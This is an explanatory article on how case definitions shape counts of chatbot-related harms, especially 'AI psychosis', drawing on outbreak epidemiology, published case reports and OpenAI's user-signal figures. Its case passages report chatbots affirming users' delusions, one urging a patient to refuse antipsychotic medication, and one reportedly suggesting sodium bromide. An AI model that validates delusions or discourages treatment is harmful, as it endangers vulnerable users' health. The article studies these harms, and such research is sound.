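# Case definitions for chatbot harms and why counts depend on them

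## What is a case definition?

A case definition is a written set of criteria for deciding whether a person or an event counts as a case of a disease or harm. Epidemiologists, who study patterns of illness in populations, agree on one before they count, because two hospitals with different criteria will report different totals even if their patients are alike. The practice developed around infections, but it now matters for a newer kind of harm. Doctors and journalists have described people who became delusional or manic during long exchanges with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and its maker, OpenAI, has published figures on users who show signs of such states. The popular label is "AI psychosis". The more careful term, "AI-associated psychosis", refers to psychotic symptoms (chiefly delusions and hallucinations) that begin or worsen in connection with chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot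 use caused them.

Whether a case counts as a chatbot harm can depend heavily on the criteria, as one English patient shows. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights, came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and talked at length with ChatGPT. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had completed the first level of enlightenment. His partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department, where he turned down the antipsychotic olanzapine, partly on the chatbot's advice. Doctors detained him for compulsory assessment.

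The same facts about this man can make him a case of AI-associated psychosis or not, depending on the wording of the definition. Under the description above he probably is one, since his delusions grew while the chatbot was affirming them. If the definition adds "with no other likely cause", he doesn't count, because Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution speculative and think the drugs are the more likely cause. He counts again if the definition requires only a first psychotic episode, heavy chatbot use and a hospital admission.

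### Parts and tiers

A case definition for an outbreak has criteria for clinical features, person, place and time. *Outbreak and Case Definitions*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the example of a student at a particular high school whose fever and cough began between 4 and 24 January 2023. Without the dates, the definition would include students who had a fever and cough at any time in the school year. CDC's training lesson *Steps of an Outbreak Investigation* says the clinical criteria should be simple and objective, such as "three or more loose bowel movements per day". Investigators must also apply the criteria in the same way to everyone they assess.

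Most of this applies to chatbots, though "place" needs an equivalent. The nearest is probably the product and its version, since the English patient was using ChatGPT-4o and another model might have answered him differently. "Time" would be the gap allowed between chatbot use and the first symptoms.

The same lesson also requires that a case definition leave out the exposure under investigation. If investigators suspect that working in the west wing of a building made people ill, they should define a case as illness among people who worked anywhere in the building, and then compare the wings. If they define it as illness among west-wing workers, every case will come from the west wing and they will have nothing to compare. The definition of AI-associated psychosis includes chatbot use, so a tally of such cases can describe the patients and their conversations but cannot show that chatbots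 make psychosis more common. Showing that would require defining psychosis without mentioning chatbots and comparing how often it occurs in users and non-users.

Since early information is often poor, most definitions come in tiers of certainty: suspected (some bodies write "possible"), probable and confirmed. The CDC lesson reprints the tiers that the Pan American Health Organization uses for meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis:

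- A suspected case has a sudden high fever and at least one further sign, such as a stiff neck, altered consciousness or a particular kind of rash.
- A probable case also has cloudy spinal fluid, or a link to a confirmed case during an epidemic.
- A confirmed case has a positive laboratory test as well.

Each step up excludes more healthy people and people with other illnesses, and also loses some real patients. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 April 2008 amending Decision 2002/253/EC* (2008), which sets out definitions for reporting infections across the European Union, builds this trade into the tiers: a possible case has high sensitivity and low specificity, and a confirmed case the reverse. (Both terms are defined below.)

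No laboratory test exists for a delusion, but a case definition can base its top tier, "confirmed", on expert judgement and on ruling out other causes. *Case Definitions for Public Health Surveillance* (Wharton, Chorba and colleagues, 1990) contains the first uniform American definitions. It classes a case of encephalitis following another infection as confirmed if the illness is compatible and a physician has diagnosed it, with no laboratory result needed. For aseptic meningitis, it requires a physician's diagnosis and the absence of laboratory evidence for bacteria or fungi. The definition of a confirmed case of vaping lung injury also relied partly on judgement and on ruling out other causes.

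### Counting and diagnosing

A surveillance definition is meant to make counts comparable, whereas a diagnosis is meant to help one patient, and a doctor may use any evidence to reach it. Wharton and colleagues give the example of an adolescent boy who has inflammation of both testicles, a known complication of mumps, and attends a school with a mumps outbreak. He does not meet the surveillance definition unless a laboratory isolates the virus. Any sensible doctor would be right to diagnose mumps without waiting for the laboratory. The health department is also right to leave him out of the count, because a total that mixes laboratory findings with a doctor's judgment cannot be compared with the next county's.

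That comparability was the reason for writing the rules down. Before 1990, state health departments and individual practitioners applied different criteria to similar patients, which made the national data less comparable. Wharton and colleagues also say that the definitions should not be used alone for purposes such as clinical diagnosis, setting standards of care, reimbursement or deciding whether to start public health action. A 1997 update, CDC's *Case Definitions for Infectious Conditions Under Public Health Surveillance*, is more direct on the last point, stating that officials should often act before they know whether the cases meet the definition. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that sees its product urging a patient to refuse medication need not wait for a confirmed case before fixing the product.

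A chatbot harm can be counted under a label that differs from the patient's diagnosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl under the heading of AI-associated psychosis. Her doctors' final diagnosis was bipolar affective disorder, and she probably also had a viral illness and had been consuming highly caffeinated energy drinks when she fell ill. The two descriptions do not conflict, because AI-associated psychosis is a category for grouping events, while the diagnosis guides her treatment. But it would be a mistake to read the number of people in the category as the number with a new disease.

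### How well a rule works

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 chatbot users, 100 have the condition. The case definition misses some of them and counts some users who don't have it.

| | Truly a case | Truly not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the definition | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Does not meet it | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the definition picks up, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Positive predictive value, which machine-learning writers call precision, is the share of people meeting the definition who are true cases, here 80 of 575, or 14%. It is low despite the high specificity because non-cases outnumber cases by 99 to 1, so wrongly including 5% of them adds 495 false positives.

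Prevalence is the share of a population that has the condition in a stated period. In the table, the true prevalence is 1%, but the definition gives an estimate of 5.75%. Suppose the epidemiologists tighten the definition until sensitivity falls to 50% and specificity rises to 99.9%. It then flags about 60 people, 50 of them correctly, and gives an estimate of 0.6%. The positive predictive value has improved from very poor to good, but the prevalence estimate is now too low instead of too high. Analysts can correct the estimate only if they know the definition's sensitivity and specificity.

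Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is in the group being tested. Suppose the original definition, with the same 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, is used on a hospital ward where 300 of 1,000 patients have the condition. It flags 240 of them correctly and 35 other patients by mistake, so 87% of the flagged patients are true cases. The same tool may perform well on a ward but badly on the general public.

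Incidence is the rate of new cases, and people often confuse it with prevalence. An illness that lasts six weeks appears in six weekly prevalence figures but only one incidence figure, so adding up a year of weekly prevalence figures does not give the number of patients.

Every rate also has a denominator, the population or amount of material in which someone counts cases. Aquilina's patient had exchanged thousands of messages with her chatbot in the three months before she reached hospital. A rate per user would count her once, while a rate per message might count hundreds of her messages as flagged.

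Ascertainment is the process by which cases are noticed and recorded. The girl's parents found her chat log after they took away her phone. The English patient had a partner and a friend who were worried about him, and he later gave his doctors the transcript. Someone who lives alone and deletes the conversation may leave no trace that connects a chatbot to the illness. Ascertainment also changes over time. According to CDC's outbreak lesson, reports of a disease can rise without any change in the disease itself, because of new reporting procedures, better diagnosis, a more conscientious nurse, a larger population, a changed definition or public attention. Press coverage has drawn public attention to "AI psychosis" since 2025, so some rise in reports would follow even if the underlying rate had not changed.

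### Loose first, tight later

Early in an outbreak, investigators usually want a loose definition that includes suspected cases as well as probable and confirmed ones. They do not yet know how far the problem extends or whom it affects, and they learn nothing from patients they leave out. Returning to a hospital for more records is also less efficient than collecting everything on the first visit, a principle the CDC lesson summarizes as "Get it while you can." Once investigators have a hypothesis to test, they tighten the definition by dropping the suspected cases and sometimes the probable ones. They do this because people without the disease are less likely to have been exposed to its cause, so including them makes the case group look more like everyone else.

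The case definitions of AIDS and SARS began narrow, so that investigators could be sure the patients they studied had the disease, and widened once a laboratory test revealed milder forms. With chatbot harms, both broad and narrow approaches are in use. Press reports include a wide range of cases, while psychiatrists have published detailed accounts of a few patients. Either can be a sound way to begin, as long as nobody quotes the broad total as though its cases were as certain as the detailed ones.

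Revising a definition can also change which patients count as cases without changing the total. In 1989, officials faced an unfamiliar illness with severe muscle pain and high counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Their initial definition required at least 2,000 eosinophils per cubic millimetre and no other known cause. The revised definition lowered the threshold to 1,000 but required muscle pain severe enough to disrupt daily life. In a CDC lesson, students apply both definitions to seven patients. Each definition yields four cases, but the revised one drops a patient whose pain was not disabling and adds one with 1,670 eosinophils.

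### How far a rule can move a count

On 1 January 1993, CDC widened its definition of AIDS, the late stage of HIV infection. Until then, an adult with HIV counted as an AIDS case after developing one of 23 listed conditions. The new definition added three illnesses to the list and a criterion based on CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys). An infected adult now also counted as a case with fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre of blood, or if CD4 cells made up less than 14% of lymphocytes. Reported cases rose 111%, from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993, according to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*. Of the 1993 cases, 55,432 were reported under the added criteria. The other 48,068 met the old criteria, 2% fewer than the year before.

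CDC cautions against concluding that AIDS had declined slightly, because the new criteria changed how clinics reported the old ones. Once a low CD4 count was enough for a report, a patient's later pneumonia might never be reported to the health department. A follow-up, CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition*, estimated when each person reported on CD4 count alone would develop one of the listed infections or cancers (the median was 19 months) and counted the person at that date. By this method, which kept to something close to the former definition, new cases rose from about 60,000 to about 62,000, or 3%, in a year when reports more than doubled.

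Part of the jump was backlog. Of the patients reported in 1993, 56% had been diagnosed in earlier years, and quarterly reports fell from 33,875 at the start of the year to 18,957 at the end. The effect also varied by state. The added criteria accounted for 35% of cases in North Carolina and 71% in Colorado, so a difference between the two states' totals would partly have reflected how much each used the new criteria. The wider definition still gave a fuller picture of severe HIV disease and recorded people at an earlier stage, but it made counts from before and after the change harder to compare.

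China's count of COVID-19 cases changed more, and in less time. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares the seven versions of the case definition that the National Health Commission issued between 15 January and 3 March 2020. Version 1 required a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia, and a full genome sequence of the virus. Version 2 accepted the much simpler PCR test. Version 4 accepted links to other affected areas and required fewer symptoms. Version 5 let doctors in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, count patients based on symptoms and a chest scan, without a virus test.

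Tsang and colleagues fitted a model of exponential growth to the daily cases and estimated that the detected share of infections rose by a factor of 7.1 from version 1 to 2, 2.8 from version 2 to 4, and 4.2 from version 4 to 5. Together, these estimates imply a more than 80-fold increase in about three weeks. If version 5 had applied from the beginning and enough tests had been available, they estimate that China would have confirmed 232,000 cases by 20 February (plausible range 161,000 to 359,000), rather than the 55,508 it reported.

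The changes in definition distorted the apparent speed of the epidemic as well as its size. Before the lockdown of 23 January, cases appeared to double every 3.6 to 4.5 days without adjustment for the changes, and every 7.0 to 8.7 days with it. The multipliers deserve some caution because the model attributes each jump to the new definition, while laboratories were also adding testing capacity during those weeks. Whichever caused the jumps, the number of recorded cases grew faster than the number of infections.

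The change to version 5 also produced two official counts. Hubei reported 14,840 new cases in one day, 13,332 of them diagnosed without a laboratory test. In its situation report of 13 February, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2020) continued to count only laboratory-confirmed cases for consistency, which left out about nine-tenths of that day's increase. WHO asked China when the other patients had fallen ill and whether some were suspected cases that had been relabelled.

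In both of these episodes the disease was spreading, so it is arguable how much the definition affected the count. Gulf War illness avoids this problem because competing definitions have been applied to the same data. Many veterans of the 1991 war report chronic fatigue, pain and trouble with memory or concentration. No diagnostic test exists, and research groups have defined the illness differently. Haley, Dever and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of disease misclassification*, applied these definitions to telephone interviews with 6,497 deployed veterans, weighted to represent the whole force.

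| Definition | What it requires | Share of deployed veterans |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | A symptom in at least two of three areas: fatigue, mood or thinking, muscle and joint pain | 41.7% |
| Modified Kansas, no exclusions | Symptoms in at least three of six areas | 39.0% |
| Modified Kansas, with exclusions | The same, leaving out people with certain other illnesses | 25.6% |
| Research | A high score on one of six statistically derived symptom patterns | 13.6% |
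| CDC Severe | The CDC criteria, with symptoms the veteran rates as severe | 10.6% |

The prevalence ranges from about one in nine to more than two in five depending on the definition, even though every estimate uses the same interviews. The exclusions in the third row removed veterans with conditions such as cancer, heart disease, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, presumably to keep out symptoms with another explanation, but they disproportionately removed the sickest veterans. A definition of chatbot harms as strict as the one for AIDS, excluding everyone with an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, might likewise discard the people most at risk.

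Haley and colleagues prefer the Research definition for studies of cause. The odds of being ill under that definition were about four times as high among veterans who had heard nerve-agent alarms during the war as among those who had not. The association was roughly half as strong under the CDC and Kansas definitions, as one would expect if those broader definitions include many people with unrelated complaints. This evidence is not conclusive, because Haley led the team that devised the Research definition and the sickest veterans may also be the most likely to remember alarms.

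Their estimates of error rates are weaker still. Without a test to check against, they had to assume that the CDC definition misses no true cases and that the Research definition includes no false ones. They report a specificity of 0.82 for the CDC definition, but that number is its positive predictive value, the share of flagged veterans who are true cases (34.2 out of 41.7). Under their assumptions, the specificity would be about 0.89. The prevalences in the table don't depend on these assumptions.

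### User signals, model behaviour and harm outcomes

Chatbot harms are more complicated to count than mumps because analysts can count what a user's messages suggest (a user signal), what the chatbot replied (model behaviour), or what happened to the person (a harm outcome). The first two are in the written record of the conversation, and searching that record is far easier than finding out what happened to the person.

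The case of Shah and Morrin's patient includes all three. He wrote that he had "cracked the code" and asked whether he had created a parallel universe. ChatGPT told him "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed" and discouraged him from taking olanzapine. He was later detained in a psychiatric unit. The chatbot's behaviour was mixed. In the same transcript, it also told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. A rater scoring individual replies would find both good and bad ones, but would have to choose between the two to score the whole conversation.

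For other patients, the three counts differ. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman, "Ms. A", who became convinced that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. Her chat logs show that ChatGPT encouraged the belief before her first admission. Three months later, again short of sleep and back on the stimulant, she relapsed and was readmitted, this time largely without encouragement from the chatbot. A register of patients would list her once, a register of hospital admissions would list her twice, and a register of harmful chatbot replies might list little or nothing for the second episode.

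Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* describes a 60-year-old who arrived in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations after three months of taking sodium bromide, which he had bought online. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the journal report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), under Incident 1166. According to the incident's title, ChatGPT reportedly suggested the chemical as a substitute for chloride. The case involves a harmful reply and a psychotic patient, but a system that scanned users' messages for delusions would have no reason to flag a question about diet. The phrase "psychotic symptoms that begin in connection with chatbot use" still covers him if read literally, although no chatbot encouraged his delusions.

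Two chatbots can also respond differently to the same user signal. After he recovered, the English patient put the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested he speak to a doctor or other health professional. A count of user signals would be the same for both products on that prompt.

The best-known number in this field counts only user signals. Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's estimate, based on automated analysis, that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 560,000 of roughly 800 million people, show signs of psychosis or mania each week. Measuring how ChatGPT answered those people, or how many of them came to harm, would require separate counts with their own rules.

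## What does "AI psychosis" mean?

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. It occurs in several illnesses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and delusional disorder, and drugs can also cause it. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* lists four kinds of psychotic symptom: delusions, hallucinations (hearing, seeing or feeling something that isn't there), disorganized speech and disorganized behaviour. Any one of them is enough to count as psychosis. Psychiatrists also look for "negative" symptoms, which are losses of something normal, such as motivation or emotional expression.

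The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". A man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him, and who takes each denial as further proof, has a delusion. Someone who believes a rumour until he is shown that it is false is only mistaken.

Nielsen and Osler (2026) point out in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that this definition does not clearly separate delusions from religious convictions, superstitions or conspiracy theories, and that the manuals list features of psychosis without explaining what it is. Their philosophical account puts less weight on whether the belief is false than on whether the person has become estranged from the world other people share, can't see how strange the conviction looks, and suffers or functions badly. A doctor can try to judge all this in an interview, but it is much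 harder to judge from chat messages, because a novelist and a deluded person might type the same sentence.

### The competing definitions

The broadest published definition doesn't require psychosis. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) defines "AI psychosis" as the onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of generative AI, though it suggests that "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" might be a more precise name. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) Nielsen and Osler object that this definition would include someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after weeks of chatbot use, even though such a patient usually knows that the worry is part of an illness. Au Yeung and colleagues did not use the definition to count cases; they ran scripted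 conversations through eight chatbot models and scored the replies. But a researcher who used it in a survey would count a lot of ordinary distress.

Popular usage is about as wide. Nielsen and Osler list four of the best-known cases that people call AI psychosis, and two of them involve teenagers who died by suicide. Their summary mentions no delusion in either case.

Several definitions do require psychotic symptoms. Nielsen and Osler quote Preda's definition of "AI-induced psychosis" as a syndrome in which such symptoms overlap with mood changes, limited insight, poor judgement and changed behaviour. It is unclear whether a patient needs all of these. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, use the same term but add a mechanism, in which the chatbot keeps confirming what an emotionally vulnerable user believes. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues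 (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, use "AI-associated psychosis" in the sense given earlier, but add that the chatbot use must be intensive or prolonged. They require no mechanism. Au Yeung is also the first author of the 2025 paper, so one researcher's definition narrowed within a year from any psychiatric symptom to psychotic ones.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, limit the label to delusional beliefs that emerge or intensify with sustained AI use. Unstable mood and poor judgement may accompany these beliefs but aren't required. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, use "AI delusions" instead of "AI psychosis" because "delusions" refers to a symptom, not a diagnosis. They consider "AI delusions" the broader term, presumably because a person can have a delusion without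 the hallucinations, disorganized thought and impairment that often accompany it.

The narrowest definitions also require that the chatbot helped construct the delusion. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) use "AI-associated delusions" for fixed false beliefs that the user and the chatbot construct together. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) define the term similarly and explicitly exclude general emotional harm and excessive trust in the chatbot. A rater applying either definition needs to know what the chatbot wrote, which usually requires the chat log.

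*Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025), a prominent paper, uses the term strictly as a descriptive label and states that it is not proposing a diagnosis. That is reasonable in a theoretical paper, but nobody could use the label to count cases because the paper sets no boundary for what qualifies.

### Are delusions enough?

The move from "psychosis" to "delusions" is based on the symptoms in the reported cases. In August 2025, Pharmaceutical Technology reported that Hamilton Morrin of King's College London, who later co-wrote the case report on the English patient, thought "AI psychosis" might be a misnomer because the cases so far really only showed delusions. Morrin and colleagues have since written that hallucinations, disordered thought and negative symptoms are uncommon in the published series. *Delusions by design?* by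 Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), a review of about 15 cases, concludes that the evidence points to chatbots reinforcing delusions, not causing new cases of schizophrenia.

The observation may partly reflect who wrote the reports. Most accounts come from journalists, who will report that a man believed he had a divine mission but may not notice that his speech was hard to follow. A doctor who examines the patient may find more symptoms. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that Pierre and colleagues' patient, who believed she could talk to her dead brother, was also agitated, with pressured speech and ideas that raced from one to the next. Tong and colleagues think some of the reported patients also had negative symptoms, such as social withdrawal. In their 2026 paper, Au Yeung and colleagues suggest instead that these patients' sociability had been redirected rather than lost, because they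 avoided people while engaging intensely with a chatbot.

Even if the observation holds, these patients could still be psychotic. According to the National Academy of Medicine, one delusion is enough for psychosis, and psychiatrists already recognize delusional disorder, which may involve few other symptoms. The better objection to "AI psychosis" is that the word "psychosis" leads people to imagine a broader illness than the reports describe.

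### Four roles for the chatbot

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous took a different approach and classified cases by the part the chatbot plays. Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, explains the scheme in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026):

- **Catalyst:** the chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them. Torous calls this the truest form of AI psychosis, and believes that it is very rare.
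- **Amplifier:** the chatbot worsens symptoms in someone with a documented history. His example is a patient who has been managing an illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night.
- **Co-author:** the chatbot encourages risky actions through a story that develops over time. In 2021, a British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had supported his belief that he was an assassin.
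- **Object:** the delusion is about the chatbot. Someone who is developing schizophrenia might decide that it has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness.

Identifying the chatbot's role gives a doctor more information than a yes or no to "Is this AI psychosis?" But the roles overlap because they depend on different facts. Whether the chatbot is a catalyst or an amplifier depends on the patient's history, whether it is a co-author depends on its replies, and whether it is the object depends on what the patient believes. If a patient with an old diagnosis thinks a chatbot is a god, and the chatbot urges her to give away her savings, her case fits three roles. Anyone who counts cases using this scheme therefore has to state whether one patient can appear under several roles.

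The catalyst role also has two possible meanings. Torous first describes it as new symptoms in a person with no previous psychotic illness, which a doctor can check in the records. Later he describes a person who was "not likely to develop the illness", which a doctor can't determine from records. Many people in their first episode of schizophrenia have no history of psychosis but would have become ill anyway, so they would meet the first definition but not the second.

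### One patient under every definition

Clara, an invented patient, is 29 and has had schizophrenia for five years, and medication has kept her well. She begins talking to a chatbot for several hours a night, and after a month she is certain that it is a conscious prisoner sending her coded pleas for help. She hears no voices and speaks clearly, but she has almost stopped eating, and her sister takes her to hospital. In her chat log, the chatbot always denied being conscious, and it suggested that she call her doctor.

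| Source and term | Does Clara count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Au Yeung and colleagues, 2025, "AI psychosis" | Yes | Any adverse psychological symptom after heavy use is enough |
| Preda, "AI-induced psychosis" | Unclear | She has a delusion and changed behaviour, but no clear change of mood |
| Tong and colleagues, "AI-induced psychosis" | Probably not | The chatbot did not confirm her belief |
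| Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026, "AI-associated psychosis" | Yes | Her psychotic symptoms returned in association with heavy use |
| Olisaeloka and colleagues, "AI psychosis" | Yes | A delusion emerged during sustained use |
| Hudon and Stip, "AI psychosis" | No answer | The label has no criteria |
| Moore and colleagues, "AI delusions" | Probably | She has a delusion, and it centres on a chatbot |
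| Morrin and colleagues and Augustin and colleagues, "AI-associated delusions" | No | The chatbot did not help to construct her belief |
| Flathers, Roux and Torous, four roles | Object, perhaps amplifier | The delusion is about the chatbot, and the late nights may have worsened her illness |

If the chatbot had told Clara she was right, she would also count under the definitions of Tong, Morrin and Augustin, even with the same symptoms. If she had only become anxious and slept badly, she would count under the 2025 definition alone. If she had deleted the log, a rater could not confidently apply the narrowest definitions to her.

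### Should it be a separate diagnosis?

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung and colleagues, August 2026) sets out the arguments for and against treating AI-associated psychosis as a distinct clinical entity, but leaves the question open. Most of the arguments in favour only support a shared case definition, which an illness can have without being a new diagnosis.

One argument for a formal diagnosis is that it might prompt doctors to ask about chatbots when someone becomes psychotic. Gaming disorder drew attention to problem gaming in a similar way after DSM-5 listed a version of it for further study and the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, adopted it in 2018. But the same paper recommends that doctors ask about chatbot use whether or not the diagnosis ever exists, and a line on the admission form would be enough to prompt them.

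Researchers need an agreed case definition to estimate prevalence and find risk factors, and regulators need one to log harms as they log the side effects of medicines. Health officials can write one before they understand a condition, as they did in 1989 for a muscle-pain illness.

Au Yeung and colleagues think the greatest benefit may be pressure on AI companies and regulators. Nielsen and Osler, who are sceptical of the category, agree that a provocative name is politically useful. But much of this pressure built up without a diagnosis. US attorneys general wrote to the leading companies in December 2025 to demand stronger safeguards, and the British charity Mind began a year-long commission on AI and mental health in 2026. The effect of such pressure may also be short-lived. Nielsen and Osler note that OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after a public outcry, then restored some of its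 friendliness within weeks when users complained.

Treatment is a better reason for a diagnosis. A diagnosis could lead to clinical guidelines and support groups, and it might persuade insurers to take the problem seriously. The benefit to patients depends on whether they need different care from other people with psychosis, which only trials can show. Torous's patient who is developing schizophrenia would presumably need the usual treatment for schizophrenia.

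The last argument in favour is that the illness itself is new. Delusions about machines date back to at least 1810, when an account described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Unlike the loom, a chatbot can agree with a delusion, add details and propose the next step, and both Au Yeung's and Augustin's papers suggest that building a delusion together in this way may be new. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, accept that chatbots make collusion easier but regard the result as a familiar illness in a contemporary form.

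The evidence so far favours Carlbring and Andersson, or at least doesn't refute them. People can develop delusions in a new way without having a new disease. Nielsen and Osler point out that messianic, persecutory and romantic delusions all existed before chatbots, and that they occur in several disorders which may need different treatment. To establish a distinct condition, someone would have to show that these patients differ from other people with similar delusions in the course of their illness or their response to treatment. Au Yeung and colleagues compare the reported cases with the manuals' descriptions of psychosis, but they call the comparison a descriptive synthesis of media and case reports and do not offer it as criteria.

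#### The case against

Psychiatrists worry about reification, which means treating a label as a real thing. Little research supports the label "AI psychosis" so far. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on it, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. Including chatbot use in the definition also makes the reasoning circular, because researchers who look for cases with both delusions and heavy chatbot use will find the two together whether or not they form a syndrome.

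Existing diagnoses may be enough. Nielsen and Osler hypothesize that many of the reported patients had acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which symptoms start suddenly and clear up within weeks. Others had a relapse of a known illness. In both cases, a doctor can already count the chatbot as a contributing factor. But a hospital database may record only the disorder, which makes the chatbot-related cases impossible to find. Recording chatbot use alongside the ordinary diagnosis would fix that without creating a new diagnosis.

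The names can also imply a cause that nobody has established. Nielsen and Osler compare "AI-induced psychosis" with "job loss psychosis", a term that would caricature how people become ill. Tong and colleagues reply that they use "induced" only to describe the cases, not to assert a cause. Yet they also prefer the word for its "greater etiological precision", and "etiological" means "relating to causes". Most readers will take "induced" to mean "caused", so "associated" is safer.

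Nielsen and Osler suggest that if chatbots could induce psychosis from scratch, rates of illness would be noticeably higher. Torous expected a wave of patients at his clinic, but none came. This is decent evidence against a large effect but little evidence against a small one, because a few extra cases per million users could add up to a large number worldwide and still go unnoticed at any one hospital.

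The term may also carry stigma. Nielsen and Osler fear that people who are attached to a chatbot will hide the attachment from their families and doctors to avoid being called psychotic. That is plausible, but Au Yeung and colleagues think that recognition could validate what patients have been through. Neither paper offers data on which effect is larger. Few people want to be called deluded, so changing the name to "AI-associated delusions" probably wouldn't help much.

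### Slang and looping effects

"AI psychosis" is also turning into slang. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people may use it for ordinary software errors or heavy use, and that some already seem to apply it to mania without psychosis or to emotional dependence. In a personal note, *On 'AI psychosis'*, Belshaw mentions the term alongside "slop" and "cognitive surrender" and discusses it as over-reliance on a tool, comparable to a betting addiction. Lehrer's *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* traces how the phrase came to cover cases that may not be clinical psychosis.

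A researcher who counts cases by searching news stories or social media for the phrase will pick up all these meanings. A formal diagnosis would not stop people from using the phrase loosely. People say they are "a bit OCD" about a tidy desk even though diagnostic manuals define obsessive-compulsive disorder. A separate technical term for cases that meet written criteria, perhaps "AI-associated psychosis", would help.

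A subtler problem is what philosophers call a looping effect. People learn that a category exists and begin to understand themselves through it, which changes how they behave and what they tell their doctors. The cases then look different, and experts revise the criteria to match. Au Yeung and colleagues think heavy media coverage could strengthen this loop for AI psychosis, and that some people may even learn the label from a chatbot. Something similar may be happening with the word "spiral". Morrin and colleagues report that online communities use it for both delusional crises and milder changes of belief, and that some of these communities now identify with the word and insist they are non-clinical. Clinics may never count their members, while other people who have read about AI psychosis may ask a doctor whether they have it.

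Au Yeung and colleagues accept that looping, in which a label changes the people it describes, is no reason to rule out a diagnosis. The popular label "AI psychosis" can have this effect even without a diagnosis. The strength of the effect is unknown, but researchers could look for it by comparing chat logs from before the 2025 press coverage with later ones. If later users describe their experiences in phrases from the news stories and earlier users don't, the label has probably begun to shape the cases.

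## What does OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis measure?

The best-known number about "AI psychosis" comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post published on 27 October 2025 that doesn't contain the phrase. The post is mostly about changes to ChatGPT's default model, but it also estimates how many users show signs of three kinds of trouble. OpenAI worded each estimate differently, so the table stays close to the original wording.

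| Kind of signal | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% show "possible signs of mental health emergencies" related to either | 0.01%, same criterion |
| Suicide | 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.05% contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% show potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03%, same criterion |

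All of these are user signals, not counts of illness or harm.

OpenAI's description of the 0.07% doesn't require that the symptoms began or worsened with chatbot use, so the figure isn't a count of AI-associated psychosis. It may well include a man who has had schizophrenia for ten years and asks ChatGPT how to quiet his voices, and a woman in a manic episode who has no psychotic symptoms.

The figure may also leave out many of the people the label was coined for, since most of the published chatbot cases involve delusions with few other symptoms. OpenAI says its taxonomy (its written scheme of what to look for) covers serious concerns such as psychosis and mania, and also "less severe signals, such as isolated delusions", but the estimate is for emergencies. The post doesn't reproduce the criteria, so it is unclear whether a user with one fixed false belief and no other symptoms counts as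 an emergency.

The two suicide figures can't be compared because they use different definitions. The message figure includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide, so it probably counts a message like "they'd all be better off without me." The user figure counts the person who wrote that message only if they also wrote something explicit about a plan or an intention. The share of weekly users who express suicidal thoughts in any form is therefore probably higher than 0.15%, but OpenAI doesn't say how much higher.

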